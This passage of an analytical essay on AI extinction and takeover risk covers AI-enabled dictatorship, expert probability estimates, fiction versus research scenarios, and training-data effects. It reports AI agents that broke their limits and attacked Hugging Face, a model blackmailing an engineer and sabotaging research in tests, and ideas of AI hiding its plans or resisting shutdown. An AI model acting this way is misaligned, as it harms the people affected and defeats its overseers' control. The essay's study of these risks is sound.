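Rules built into AI systems are another possible protection. The Forethought paper recommends training AI to obey the law and refuse to help with coups. It also recommends limiting how many machines any one person can command and having several companies supply military AI, so that secret loyalties in one company's systems would not be enough for a coup. Machines could be safer than soldiers in one respect, because someone planning a coup with human troops can look for a unit that will obey, but if one copy of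 an AI reliably refuses, the others probably will too. But a flaw in one copy could also affect them all. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were breaking their limits, so training does not yet reliably make AI refuse.

Someone also has to interpret the rules. In a constitutional crisis, a president and a court may both claim to have the law on their side. If military robots always obeyed a committee of judges, the judges could stage a coup. If the robots decided for themselves, they would have a veto over the elected government, which is a smaller version of the problem Sparrow describes. A determined leader might also remove the rules first. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar still think the rules would help, because many people seize power only when they get an easy opportunity.

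A more general reason for doubt is that people have often been wrong about which tyrannies would last. In 1979 the political scientist Jeane Kirkpatrick wrote that the century's history gave no grounds for expecting radical totalitarian regimes to transform themselves. The Soviet Union dissolved twelve years later. The economist David Glasner, writing as it fell apart, said the speed of the collapse had stunned almost everyone.

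This record is weaker evidence about a regime run by machines, because past regimes depended on people who could refuse to cooperate. Caplan blames weak leaders for the fall of the Soviet Union, whereas Glasner thought the system was collapsing at its foundations and that no amount of foreign aid could save it. If Glasner was right, robot soldiers alone would not have been enough, and a ruler would also need AI to fix the economy. AI could plausibly help a dictatorship last for several generations. The claim that it would last for ever relies on knowing every way such a regime could fail, and the experts of 1979 did not know that even about a government they had studied for decades.

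### Who could stop either ruler

A superintelligence could dominate people itself, or a dictator could dominate them with loyal machines. Safety research that made AI do exactly what its operator wants would make an AI takeover less likely, but it would also give a would-be dictator better soldiers. AI that put the law above its operator's orders might reduce both risks, if people could agree on what the law required.

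A human ruler would be easier to restrain than a superintelligence. He would grow old, and rivals could bargain with him, threaten him or build AI systems of their own. Legislatures can also prepare with familiar methods, such as dividing command of the armed forces and buying from competing suppliers. The possible checks on a superintelligence are other AI systems of similar ability, human control of its power supply, or a decision not to build it. People would have to put any of these in place before it became too powerful to stop.

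The dictator could also lose power to the machines. Once he had replaced his human soldiers and officials with them, he would have nobody to call on if they stopped obeying him, and they would control him along with everyone else.

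## How likely experts think extinction is, and what the numbers are worth

Nobody can measure how likely human extinction is, so the published figures are people's judgements. They are easy to misquote because they refer to different outcomes over different periods.

The philosopher Toby Ord gave some of the best-known estimates in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. In 2022, experts and superforecasters answered questions about the main threats to humanity in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the main results. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* is the latest in a series of surveys of people who publish at leading AI venues. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks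 from AI* reports the answers a panel of AI experts gave in May and June 2026.

Two scientists made widely reported statements in September 2026. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of modern AI, told the BBC that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate" (International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* has the interview). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance above 10 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*

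| Who, and when they answered | Outcome | By when | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe, any cause | About 2120 | 1 in 6 |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from AI | About 2120 | 10% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Extinction, any cause | 2100 | 6% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction, any cause | 2100 | 1% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI | 2100 | 3% |
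| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, from AI | No date | 5% |
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | The same | No date | 10% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
| Hinton, September 2026 | AI kills everyone | Within a decade | 10% "not unreasonable" |
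| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills everyone | Within a decade | Over 10% |

The figures for groups are medians, so about half of each group gave a higher answer and half a lower one.

### What each number counts

Ten per cent appears several times in the table, with different meanings. Hinton and Hubinger were estimating the chance that every human would die within ten years. AI Impacts set no deadline and included permanent disempowerment, which people could survive. Its figure doesn't separate extinction from disempowerment.

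This difference often disappears when people repeat the number. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described the median view in the AI Impacts survey as "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". Dates also change. A summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times article gives the date of human extinction by AI as "this decade", but Hubinger said within the next decade, a period that ends about six years later.

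Hinton's and Hubinger's estimates are well above the typical expert's. Even assuming rapid AI progress, the median member of the 2026 panel gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050. That 5 per cent includes the chance of an AI killing everyone in a few years, so the panel's figure for extinction should be lower.

Other estimates use much lower thresholds. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a study led by researchers at MIT, in which 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. A catastrophe could be a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, an amount Hurricane Katrina caused in 2005. Some personal estimates have no clear threshold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Anthropic's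 chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave a 10 to 25 per cent chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", which many people could survive.

### Four months of argument

The tournament was an attempt to settle such disagreements by discussion. From June to October 2022, 169 people made forecasts about nuclear war, disease, AI and other threats. They forecast alone, then in teams from their own group, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 for decades, so the organisers also tried paying people for predicting what other participants would say.

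*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the experts and superforecasters did not materially change each other's views. At the end, the experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI was still about eight times the superforecasters'.

The format may partly explain this. Participants who commented on the results recalled working in teams of a dozen people, mostly with anonymous usernames, and waiting more than a week for feedback. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

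But the participants disagreed about more than AI. People who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high ones for disease and nuclear war as well, which suggests they disagreed about how fragile humanity is in general. The superforecasters thought nuclear war was about seven times as likely as an engineered disease to cause extinction. Ord thought engineered disease was about thirty times as dangerous as nuclear war, though he was estimating existential catastrophe, which is broader than extinction. Research on nuclear winter fits Ord's ranking better.

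In a later study, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group gave a 20 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12 per cent. The two groups worked together to find questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. Such questions are hard to find, because the most and least worried people in the earlier tournament had mostly agreed about the near future. Those people differed more over whether to trust detailed arguments about AI or humanity's long record of surviving disasters.

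### How the short-term forecasts turned out

The organisers have now scored 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance, and the experts 8.6 per cent. On four questions about AI progress, including performance on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and the experts 24.6 per cent.

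This counts against the superforecasters' view of AI, but less than it may seem. The four questions all depended on how fast language models would improve, so the superforecasters may have made one mistake rather than four. Over all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. For example, both expected far more progress in removing carbon dioxide from the air than there has been. Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat a simple rule that assumed current trends would continue.

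The organisers had hoped to use forecasters' short-term accuracy to judge whose long-term estimates to trust. So far they have not been able to, because the most accurate forecasters were about as worried about extinction as the others.

Correcting the superforecasters' mistake about AI progress might not change their estimates of extinction much. In the 2023 exercise with Carlsmith's six conditions, treating the arrival of powerful AI as certain would raise their total only from 0.2 to 0.3 per cent. They were optimistic mostly because they expected people to stop a disaster from spreading, which the tournament's short-term questions did not test.

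### Why the numbers are hard to trust

A weather forecaster who gives a 30 per cent chance of rain can check how often it rained on the days she gave that forecast. Nobody can check forecasts of human extinction this way, because extinction has never happened. Humanity's 200,000 years of survival let us estimate an upper limit on the risk of natural extinction, but we have no similar record for AI, because no AI has been able to threaten humanity for even a year.

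Waiting will not help much. Suppose someone is equally unsure whether the risk over the next decade is 1 per cent or 10 per cent. If humanity survives the decade, the probability that 10 per cent was the right figure falls only from 50 per cent to

0.90 / (0.90 + 0.99) ≈ 48 per cent.

If humanity dies out, nobody will be left to learn from it.

The answers also depend on the wording of the question. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says the survey randomly assigns people different versions of a question as a check. In 2023 the median probability was 5 per cent that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment, but 10 per cent that human inability to control AI would cause it. The second outcome is one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more likely. The 2024 survey had a similar problem with dates. Researchers gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than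 people by 2042, but an even chance that every occupation would be automated only by 2098. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the survey's organisers cannot fully explain the 56-year gap.

The largest effect of wording came from a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament. When the organisers asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages, the estimates fell by a factor of about a million. One commenter on the results wondered whether the percentage scale had also distorted experts' estimates. An employee of the institute replied that the effect was probably smaller for experts, because they had usually thought about their figures beforehand. That seems right, but the commenter pointed out that even a thousandfold drop would make a huge difference. Nobody seems to have run the same test on experts.

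Another problem is that the people who answer may not be typical of experts. AI Impacts invited nearly 20,000 researchers to take part in its 2024 survey, and about one in ten replied. It thinks the leading AI companies are underrepresented because their staff now publish less. In the tournament, 42 per cent of the experts had been to a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a threat to humanity, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an extreme example, in which people who came to a talk at Harvard answered nearly the same question as AI Impacts had asked in 2023. Their median was about 50 per cent, compared with 5 per cent in the AI Impacts survey. Small changes in the question and two more years of AI progress may explain some of the difference, but people who go to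 a talk on AI risk are probably more worried than most.

Interviews with AI researchers have the same weakness. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes an interview series in which Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about half. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10 per cent. Its makers found participants through their own contacts and admit that the sample is not representative.

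People who know each other may also be repeating one shared guess. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported in November that prominent figures had become much more alarmed within weeks. Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, saw a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. The magazine calls such short timelines an outlier, and notes that the community is so small that two of the three people it quotes are married to each other. Their warnings may be correct, but they are not three independent pieces of evidence.

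Even the full AI Impacts survey shows little agreement. The median answer was 10 per cent, but the writer Richard Hanania points out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the researchers gave 1 per cent or less and another quarter gave 25 per cent or more.

### Whether a poor number is better than none

Hussein Abbass, a professor of computing at UNSW Canberra, calls these percentages "absolutely unscientific" (quoted by Prothom Alo). He thinks people can still manage the situation, though he wants governments to regulate. Hinton partly agrees. He told the BBC that nobody knows how to estimate the risk, and had earlier said on CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "just making a wild guess".

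Abbass is right if a scientific probability has to come from data or a tested model. But a government still has to decide how much to spend on safety and whether to let companies build more powerful systems. If it does nothing because the risk is unknown, it is acting as though the risk were small enough to ignore. Stating a number at least lets other people see and challenge the assumption.

Some sceptics suspect the warnings are marketing, since Anthropic and OpenAI are expected to sell shares soon and a frightening product looks powerful. This is a good reason not to rely on company staff alone. But Hubinger also said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making a superintelligence safe, which is unlikely to attract investors. Most of the people in the AI Impacts survey own no shares in either company.

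A simple calculation shows when the size of the number matters. Let *N* be the number of people alive, *p* the risk of extinction, *r* the share of that risk a policy would remove, and *L* the number of lives the policy would cost. If only the lives of people now living count, the policy is worthwhile when

*N* × *p* × *r* > *L*.

Suppose a ten-year halt to more powerful AI would remove half the risk, but would also delay new medicines, leading to 100 million deaths. With 8.3 billion people alive and a 1 per cent risk, the halt would save about 42 million lives on average, so it would do more harm than good. With a 10 per cent risk, it would save 415 million and be clearly worthwhile. The break-even risk is about 2.4 per cent, which is between the two groups' estimates for AI in the tournament.

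Suppose stricter testing would remove a tenth of the risk but cause 1 million deaths by slowing progress a little. It would save about 8 million lives if the risk is 1 per cent and 83 million if it is 10 per cent, so people who disagree about the risk can still agree on the testing. The testing would cause more deaths than it prevented if the risk were below about 0.12 per cent, which is also the figure the sceptics gave in the 22-person study.

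These values of *r* and *L* are invented, and real estimates would be almost as uncertain as *p*. Counting future generations, as Huemer does, would make both policies worthwhile at far lower risks.

People can also agree that a risk is too high without agreeing on its size. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that most of the national security experts it surveyed thought the risk of an AI catastrophe was at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI. One of Hanania's readers argued that policy should aim to make the risk of extinction hundreds of times smaller, and that this goal is much the same whether the risk is 2 per cent or 17 per cent.

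Another reader noted that a low estimate may already assume that governments will act. Some members of the 2026 panel gave low figures because they expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. If a government rejected such rules because the estimates were low, it would remove the reason they were low.

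## How these scenarios differ from science fiction

Some critics think it is pointless to refine these estimates because the scenarios behind them are science fiction. The most serious objection comes from Heidy Khlaaf, who argues that a scientific claim has to be falsifiable, meaning some possible observation would show it to be wrong. If a superintelligence might always have a plan that nobody has thought of, failing to find one could never count as evidence against the prediction.

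Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu make a similar complaint from inside the industry in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025). They work at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate human work, and critics tell them this will destroy the world. They want to reply, but say there is no standard argument to respond to and no single text that unites the people who warn of disaster.

Other critics ask why people find the warnings attractive. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade works for the security company SentinelOne and sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council. CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) quotes him as calling the arguments "sci-fi" that appeals to "a certain childish style of thinking". He thinks the arguments tempt AI companies because they help with recruitment. In a CNN story carried by Scripps News, Herbert Lin of Stanford said programmers find it seductive to watch a machine come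 to life, and so come to expect limitless progress.

These motives may explain why some people believe the warnings, but they don't show that the warnings are false. Decades before any AI company was recruiting staff, Alan Turing and I. J. Good argued that machines might overtake people. Mechanize also has a commercial interest in rejecting the warnings.

Khlaaf's demand is fair, but it applies to some claims more than others. "AI could one day kill everyone" is a claim about what is possible, and no observation could refute it, just as none could refute the claim that a cure for ageing is possible. But parts of the argument behind it could be refuted. For example, instrumental convergence predicts that agents will gather access beyond their task. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did this, but they might not have. The prediction that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence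 is falsifiable too, though the only complete test is to build one. Khlaaf's objection is strongest against the claim that a machine would find a method beyond human imagination.

### What films change

Researchers' scenarios differ on almost every point from the plot of *The Terminator* (1984) and its first sequel. In those films, an American defence computer called Skynet becomes self-aware, starts a nuclear war and sends armed robots to hunt the survivors, who defeat it about thirty years later.

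Machines in fiction often hate people. In Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967), a computer keeps the last five humans alive so that it can torture them. In Nick Bostrom's best-known example, from 2003, an AI with no malice turns the Earth, and then parts of space, into paper clip factories because its goal is to make as many paper clips as possible. But some fictional machines have motives much like those of Omohundro's chess robot. Skynet attacks because its operators try to switch it off, and HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), turns on crew members who plan to disconnect it, which it thinks would endanger the mission.

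Skynet becomes dangerous when it becomes self-aware. In most research scenarios, consciousness makes no difference, since a chess program can beat a grandmaster without feeling anything. The danger depends on the system's goals, abilities and access to the world.

Humanoid robots suit films partly because actors can play them, but an attacker would have little use for such robots. The RAND study looked at nuclear weapons, diseases and gases, and the agents in 2026 used stolen credentials. In research scenarios, robots matter more as replacements for the people who run power stations.

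Films also usually include a fight, which people tend to win. Yudkowsky and Soares expect people to lose to a superintelligence, and a system that planned well would have no reason to reveal itself before it was confident of winning. Gradual disempowerment could happen without a fight. The more hopeful superforecasters expected humanity to recover, but that recovery would probably come more from new laws and safer products than from fighting.

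Science fiction is more varied than *The Terminator*. In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), a defence computer takes control of the world to prevent war, and nobody defeats it. In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), robots whose duty is to protect people stop them from doing anything risky. There are so many stories that almost any scenario will resemble one of them.

### How stories distort judgement

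In a 2002 paper, Bostrom described good-story bias. People judge what is realistic partly by films and novels, which tend to leave out events that would make a dull plot. He asked how often anyone had seen a film in which humankind suddenly goes extinct, with no warning and no successor. People may therefore underrate dull dangers, such as a slow loss of bargaining power, and overrate dangers that have a villain. They may also overrate their chances of survival, because fictional heroes often escape.

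Yudkowsky argued in a 2007 essay that fiction is not evidence. An author chooses events to suit the story, so *The Terminator* is not a case in which AI turned out badly. But once someone mentions the film, people tend to discuss how reality would differ from it instead of starting from what they know about machines. Others dismiss a danger just because a film has shown something similar.

*Culture in the Code* (2026) suggests that old stories have influenced both sides of the debate about AI. From Talos, the bronze giant of Greek myth, to Čapek's robots, storytellers have imagined that people can create minds that will either obey or rebel. The paper suggests this may explain why people who fear AI and people who want to speed it up both treat human-level AI as inevitable, and disagree only about whether it will be wonderful or fatal. Both groups might also think it inevitable because they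 have watched AI improve quickly.

Detail can mislead people even when the subject is familiar. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked others how likely it was that both this suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland would happen. The second group's estimates were about three times as high on average, even though two events together cannot be more likely than one of them alone. The invasion gave a reason for the break in relations, which made a better story. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

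Suppose a story has ten steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole story is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11 per cent,

even though every step sounds likely. A detailed scenario such as *AI 2027* is therefore much less probable than it may feel to someone reading it.

Sceptics can make the opposite mistake. If there are ten independent routes to a disaster, each with a 1 per cent chance, the chance that at least one leads there is

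1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 10 per cent.

Someone who studied the routes separately could correctly call each one very unlikely and still miss that together they pose a substantial danger. Ruling out one route would lower the total probability only from 9.6 to 8.6 per cent, whereas reducing a single step of the ten-step story from 80 to 10 per cent would lower the probability of the whole story to about 1.3 per cent.

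Extinction by AI has features of both examples, because the routes share some steps. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a powerful AI has the goal of killing everyone, and that each of ten methods would then have a 10 per cent chance of working. Each method still has a 1 per cent chance overall, but the total is 0.1 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰), or about 6.5 per cent. Adding more methods could never raise the total above 10 per cent. Making an AI less likely to have that goal would reduce the danger from all the methods at once.

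### Wells's atomic bombs

H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in his 1914 novel *The World Set Free*. In the novel, airmen drop the bombs by hand, and they go on exploding for weeks. Nobody at the time knew how to build such a weapon, but physicists had measured the heat that radium gives off, and Wells had read about it in a book by the chemist Frederick Soddy.

Leo Szilard read Wells's novel in 1932. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, said that anyone who expected the transformation of atoms to become a source of power was talking moonshine. Szilard saw a newspaper report of the speech and soon afterwards thought of the nuclear chain reaction while crossing a London street. He later assigned his patent on the idea to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. He explained that he knew what it would mean because he had read Wells.

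In 1933, atomic bombs were still an idea from an H. G. Wells novel, but that was no reason to think them impossible. Wells was not a reliable prophet, either. In *The First Men in the Moon* (1901), his travellers reach the Moon with cavorite, a substance that blocks gravity, and nobody has found anything like it. Of the two inventions, only the bomb was supported by measurements. The heat of radium showed that atoms contained enormous amounts of energy, while no experiment suggested that anything could block gravity.

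### The outages of November 2026

In September 2026, Dario Amodei warned that within months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet. CityNews reported that some experts thought the idea was far-fetched. Two months later, several important computer systems failed within five days, and a member of the US cabinet suggested that AI was responsible.

A Microsoft outage on 12 November disrupted Outlook and Teams. The next day, a communications failure affected 17 of the 22 centres from which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) controls high-altitude traffic, and flights across the country stayed on the ground for nearly five hours. On 16 November, JPMorgan Chase had delays processing transactions, and United Airlines held its departures for about an hour and 40 minutes.

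That evening Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security, told Fox News that "super intelligence" might be to blame. IBTimes UK's *Markwayne Mullin Cites 'Guy That's Very Smart With Tech' on AI Theory* (2026) reports that he got the idea from a contact he would not name, who had suggested that programs able to write and repair their own code were overwhelming older systems. Mullin said this made sense to him because he was 98 per cent certain there had been no cyberattack. But even without an attack, ordinary faults could have caused the incidents. Mullin also said the government's cybersecurity agency had told him that they were unrelated.

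The term "super intelligence", which refers to a machine far beyond human ability, also made the theory sound more dramatic than it was. Edwards explains in *DHS Says AI Could Be Responsible For Outages* that Mullin was using it as another name for AI.

Investigators and companies gave separate explanations for the failures. According to WSB Radio's *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop*, FAA head Bryan Bedford told Congress on 1 December that a technician had tried and failed to install a router in El Dorado, Arkansas, in October. On 13 November the technician tried again and forced the installation through, unaware that the fibre-optic line had a fault. This flooded a backup copper line with signals, which spread through the network. Outlook India reports about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. Microsoft blamed a software defect,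 extra traffic and reduced server capacity, and ruled out AI agents as a cause. Chase found a software bug, and United's pilots reported trouble with a system that calculates an aircraft's weight.

Those involved in the FAA failure disagree about who was at fault, but none of the accounts cited here blames AI. Hanson (2026), in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, reports that the contractor, L3Harris, blames an incompatibility between two types of router. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy says the equipment was sound and L3Harris configured it wrongly (AVweb's *Duffy Grilled Over Nationwide Ground Stop* covers his testimony). Jalopnik's *FAA Details Arkansas Network Problems That Ground Stopped An Entire Country* adds that an unnecessary default setting on the router contributed to the flood.

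The timing of the ground stop might have suggested that AI was involved, because three days earlier the FAA had announced the nationwide expansion of SMART, an AI tool that helps specialists manage air traffic. The New Republic's *Markwayne Mullin's Strategy for FAA Mess Is to Push Wild Theories* calls the timing convenient. Officials and the tool's developer deny that SMART was involved, though they have an interest in doing so. But nobody has explained how SMART could have caused the flood, and the router fault explains it without AI. That explanation may change, because the FAA's findings are still preliminary and Duffy said on 2 December that L3Harris had not yet handed over its logs.

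The short time between the four failures is also weak evidence of a common cause. If large outages struck at random about 30 times a year, four or more would fall in the same five-day block about once every 16 years. People also pay more attention to smaller failures after a large one, and United's short delay might otherwise have received little notice.

Some coverage went further than the evidence. The headline of *The Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) presents Mullin's guess as an admission. Ted Lieu, a congressman with a degree in computer science, asked for facts first and pointed out that the cause might be AI, other software bugs or old equipment. Investigators of the attack on Hugging Face had the agents' messages and written reasoning to study, while Mullin did not even name a program.

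### Stories in the training data

Fiction might influence AI directly. Language models learn from text that includes stories about hostile machines, and a model that learns to predict that AI systems will betray people might then behave that way itself. Alex Turner, one of the researchers behind the power-seeking theorems, raised this worry in March 2025 in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*, published under the name TurnTrout.

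Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training four versions of a small language model from scratch. The first learned from ordinary web text. The second learned from web text with most material about AI removed, including science fiction villains such as HAL 9000. The other two learned from ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly for one model and well for the other. The researchers then gave each model thousands of two-option dilemmas, such as whether to make its successor loyal to its developers' goals or to its own. The table gives the share of dilemmas in which each model chose the misaligned action.

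| Training text | Dilemmas like those in the added documents | Other dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Training on text about AI clearly affected the models' choices. But Tice and colleagues removed news and research along with fiction, so the results don't show how much stories contribute. The added documents about bad AI had no effect on the other dilemmas. After all four models received further training in helpfulness and safety, the one trained with those documents chose misaligned actions less often than the one trained on ordinary text. The documents about good AI still reduced misaligned choices, to 9 per cent compared with 34 per cent for ordinary text. These models were far less capable than today's leading systems,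 and they only chose between written answers.

Anthropic studied a larger model in the test where Claude could blackmail an engineer. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) think the model probably learned from science fiction how an AI would behave in such a situation. In a related test about sabotaging research, it misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests it was partly playing a character. Training on documents about Claude's principles, together with stories about admirable AI, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

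This shows that good stories can improve behaviour, but it doesn't prove that bad stories caused the blackmail, since a treatment can work without addressing the cause of a problem. Kutasov and colleagues also reduced misconduct to about zero with a small set of conversations in which the model advised people on ethical dilemmas.

AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that later training matters much more than the text a model is first trained on, and notes that Claude mostly behaves like the helpful assistant its makers wanted rather than the Terminator. The Hugging Face attack fits this view, because OpenAI found that its training had rewarded cheating. Fiction may make some bad behaviour more likely, but it seems unlikely to be the main cause. Even if it were, adding good examples would probably be a better remedy than removing discussion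 of the danger, since it worked much better in the experiment by Tice and colleagues.

### Nine cases side by side

The four questions about mechanism, quantities, evidence and possible refutation apply to every case, whether or not a novelist thought of it first.

| Case | Mechanism | Quantities | Evidence | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burning atmosphere | Fusing nitrogen heats the air around it | Dangerous temperature is about 100,000 times what a bomb produces | Calculations, laboratory measurements, nuclear tests | Air losing heat faster than fusion supplies it, which physicists found |
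| Nuclear winter | Soot blocks sunlight and crops fail | 150 million tonnes of soot could leave 5.3 of 6.7 billion people without food | Models of fires, climate and harvests | Soot staying low, or some regions still growing food |
| Self-replicators | Nanomachines eat living things, or mirror bacteria evade immune systems | Heat and energy limit the machines; growth rates of mirror bacteria are unknown | Calculations for machines, tests on separate mirror molecules | Strong immune responses to mirror molecules |
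| Superhuman AI | A misaligned system seeks power to reach its goal | No measure of how capable it would have to be | Arguments, theorems and tests of existing AI | Training that reliably produces the intended goals |
| Physical means of killing | Disease, heat-trapping gases or other weapons | Killing all but one person in 1.7 million leaves about 5,000 | RAND's study of three methods | Isolated groups surviving, or the AI failing without human workers |
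| AI agents in 2026 | Agents break limits to complete a task | About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face | Records of real events | Break-ins becoming rare once companies fix their tests and training |
| Forced labour | AI compels people to do work it needs | Force must cost less than wages or robots | Economic history, but no case with a machine as master | Robots becoming cheap, or people working willingly |
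| Gradual disempowerment | Institutions stop needing people | Workers now receive about 60% of US GDP | Oil states and economic models | People keeping their influence as AI does more of the work |
| Kind machines and dictators | A ruler no longer depends on people | No measure of how long such rule would last | Political theory and the history of coups | Rivals or laws that can still remove the ruler |

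None of the nine has caused extinction or put a machine in charge of humanity, so people have to infer these outcomes from evidence about part of a process, such as how soot rises or how an agent cheats. Some of these inferences are safer than others. Bethe could compare the heat that air loses with the heat that fusion produces, but nobody has a unit for how much more capable than people an AI would have to be to cause either one. The best-documented AI case, the break-ins of 2026, also had the mildest consequences.

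H. G. Wells could leave cavorite, his fictional gravity-blocking material, unexplained, but a scientist who predicts a disaster must answer questions about it and may have to withdraw the prediction. Closer study has weakened some of these fears, such as grey goo, and strengthened others, such as mirror bacteria.

The cases also differ in how much people could do once the danger had begun. Nobody could have put out a burning atmosphere. After a nuclear war, people could share food and plant hardier crops. They could respond to most of the AI scenarios by disconnecting systems, refusing to cooperate or changing the law. Forecasts of those scenarios therefore depend partly on how people would behave, which is harder to calculate than a physical quantity such as the temperature of a fireball.
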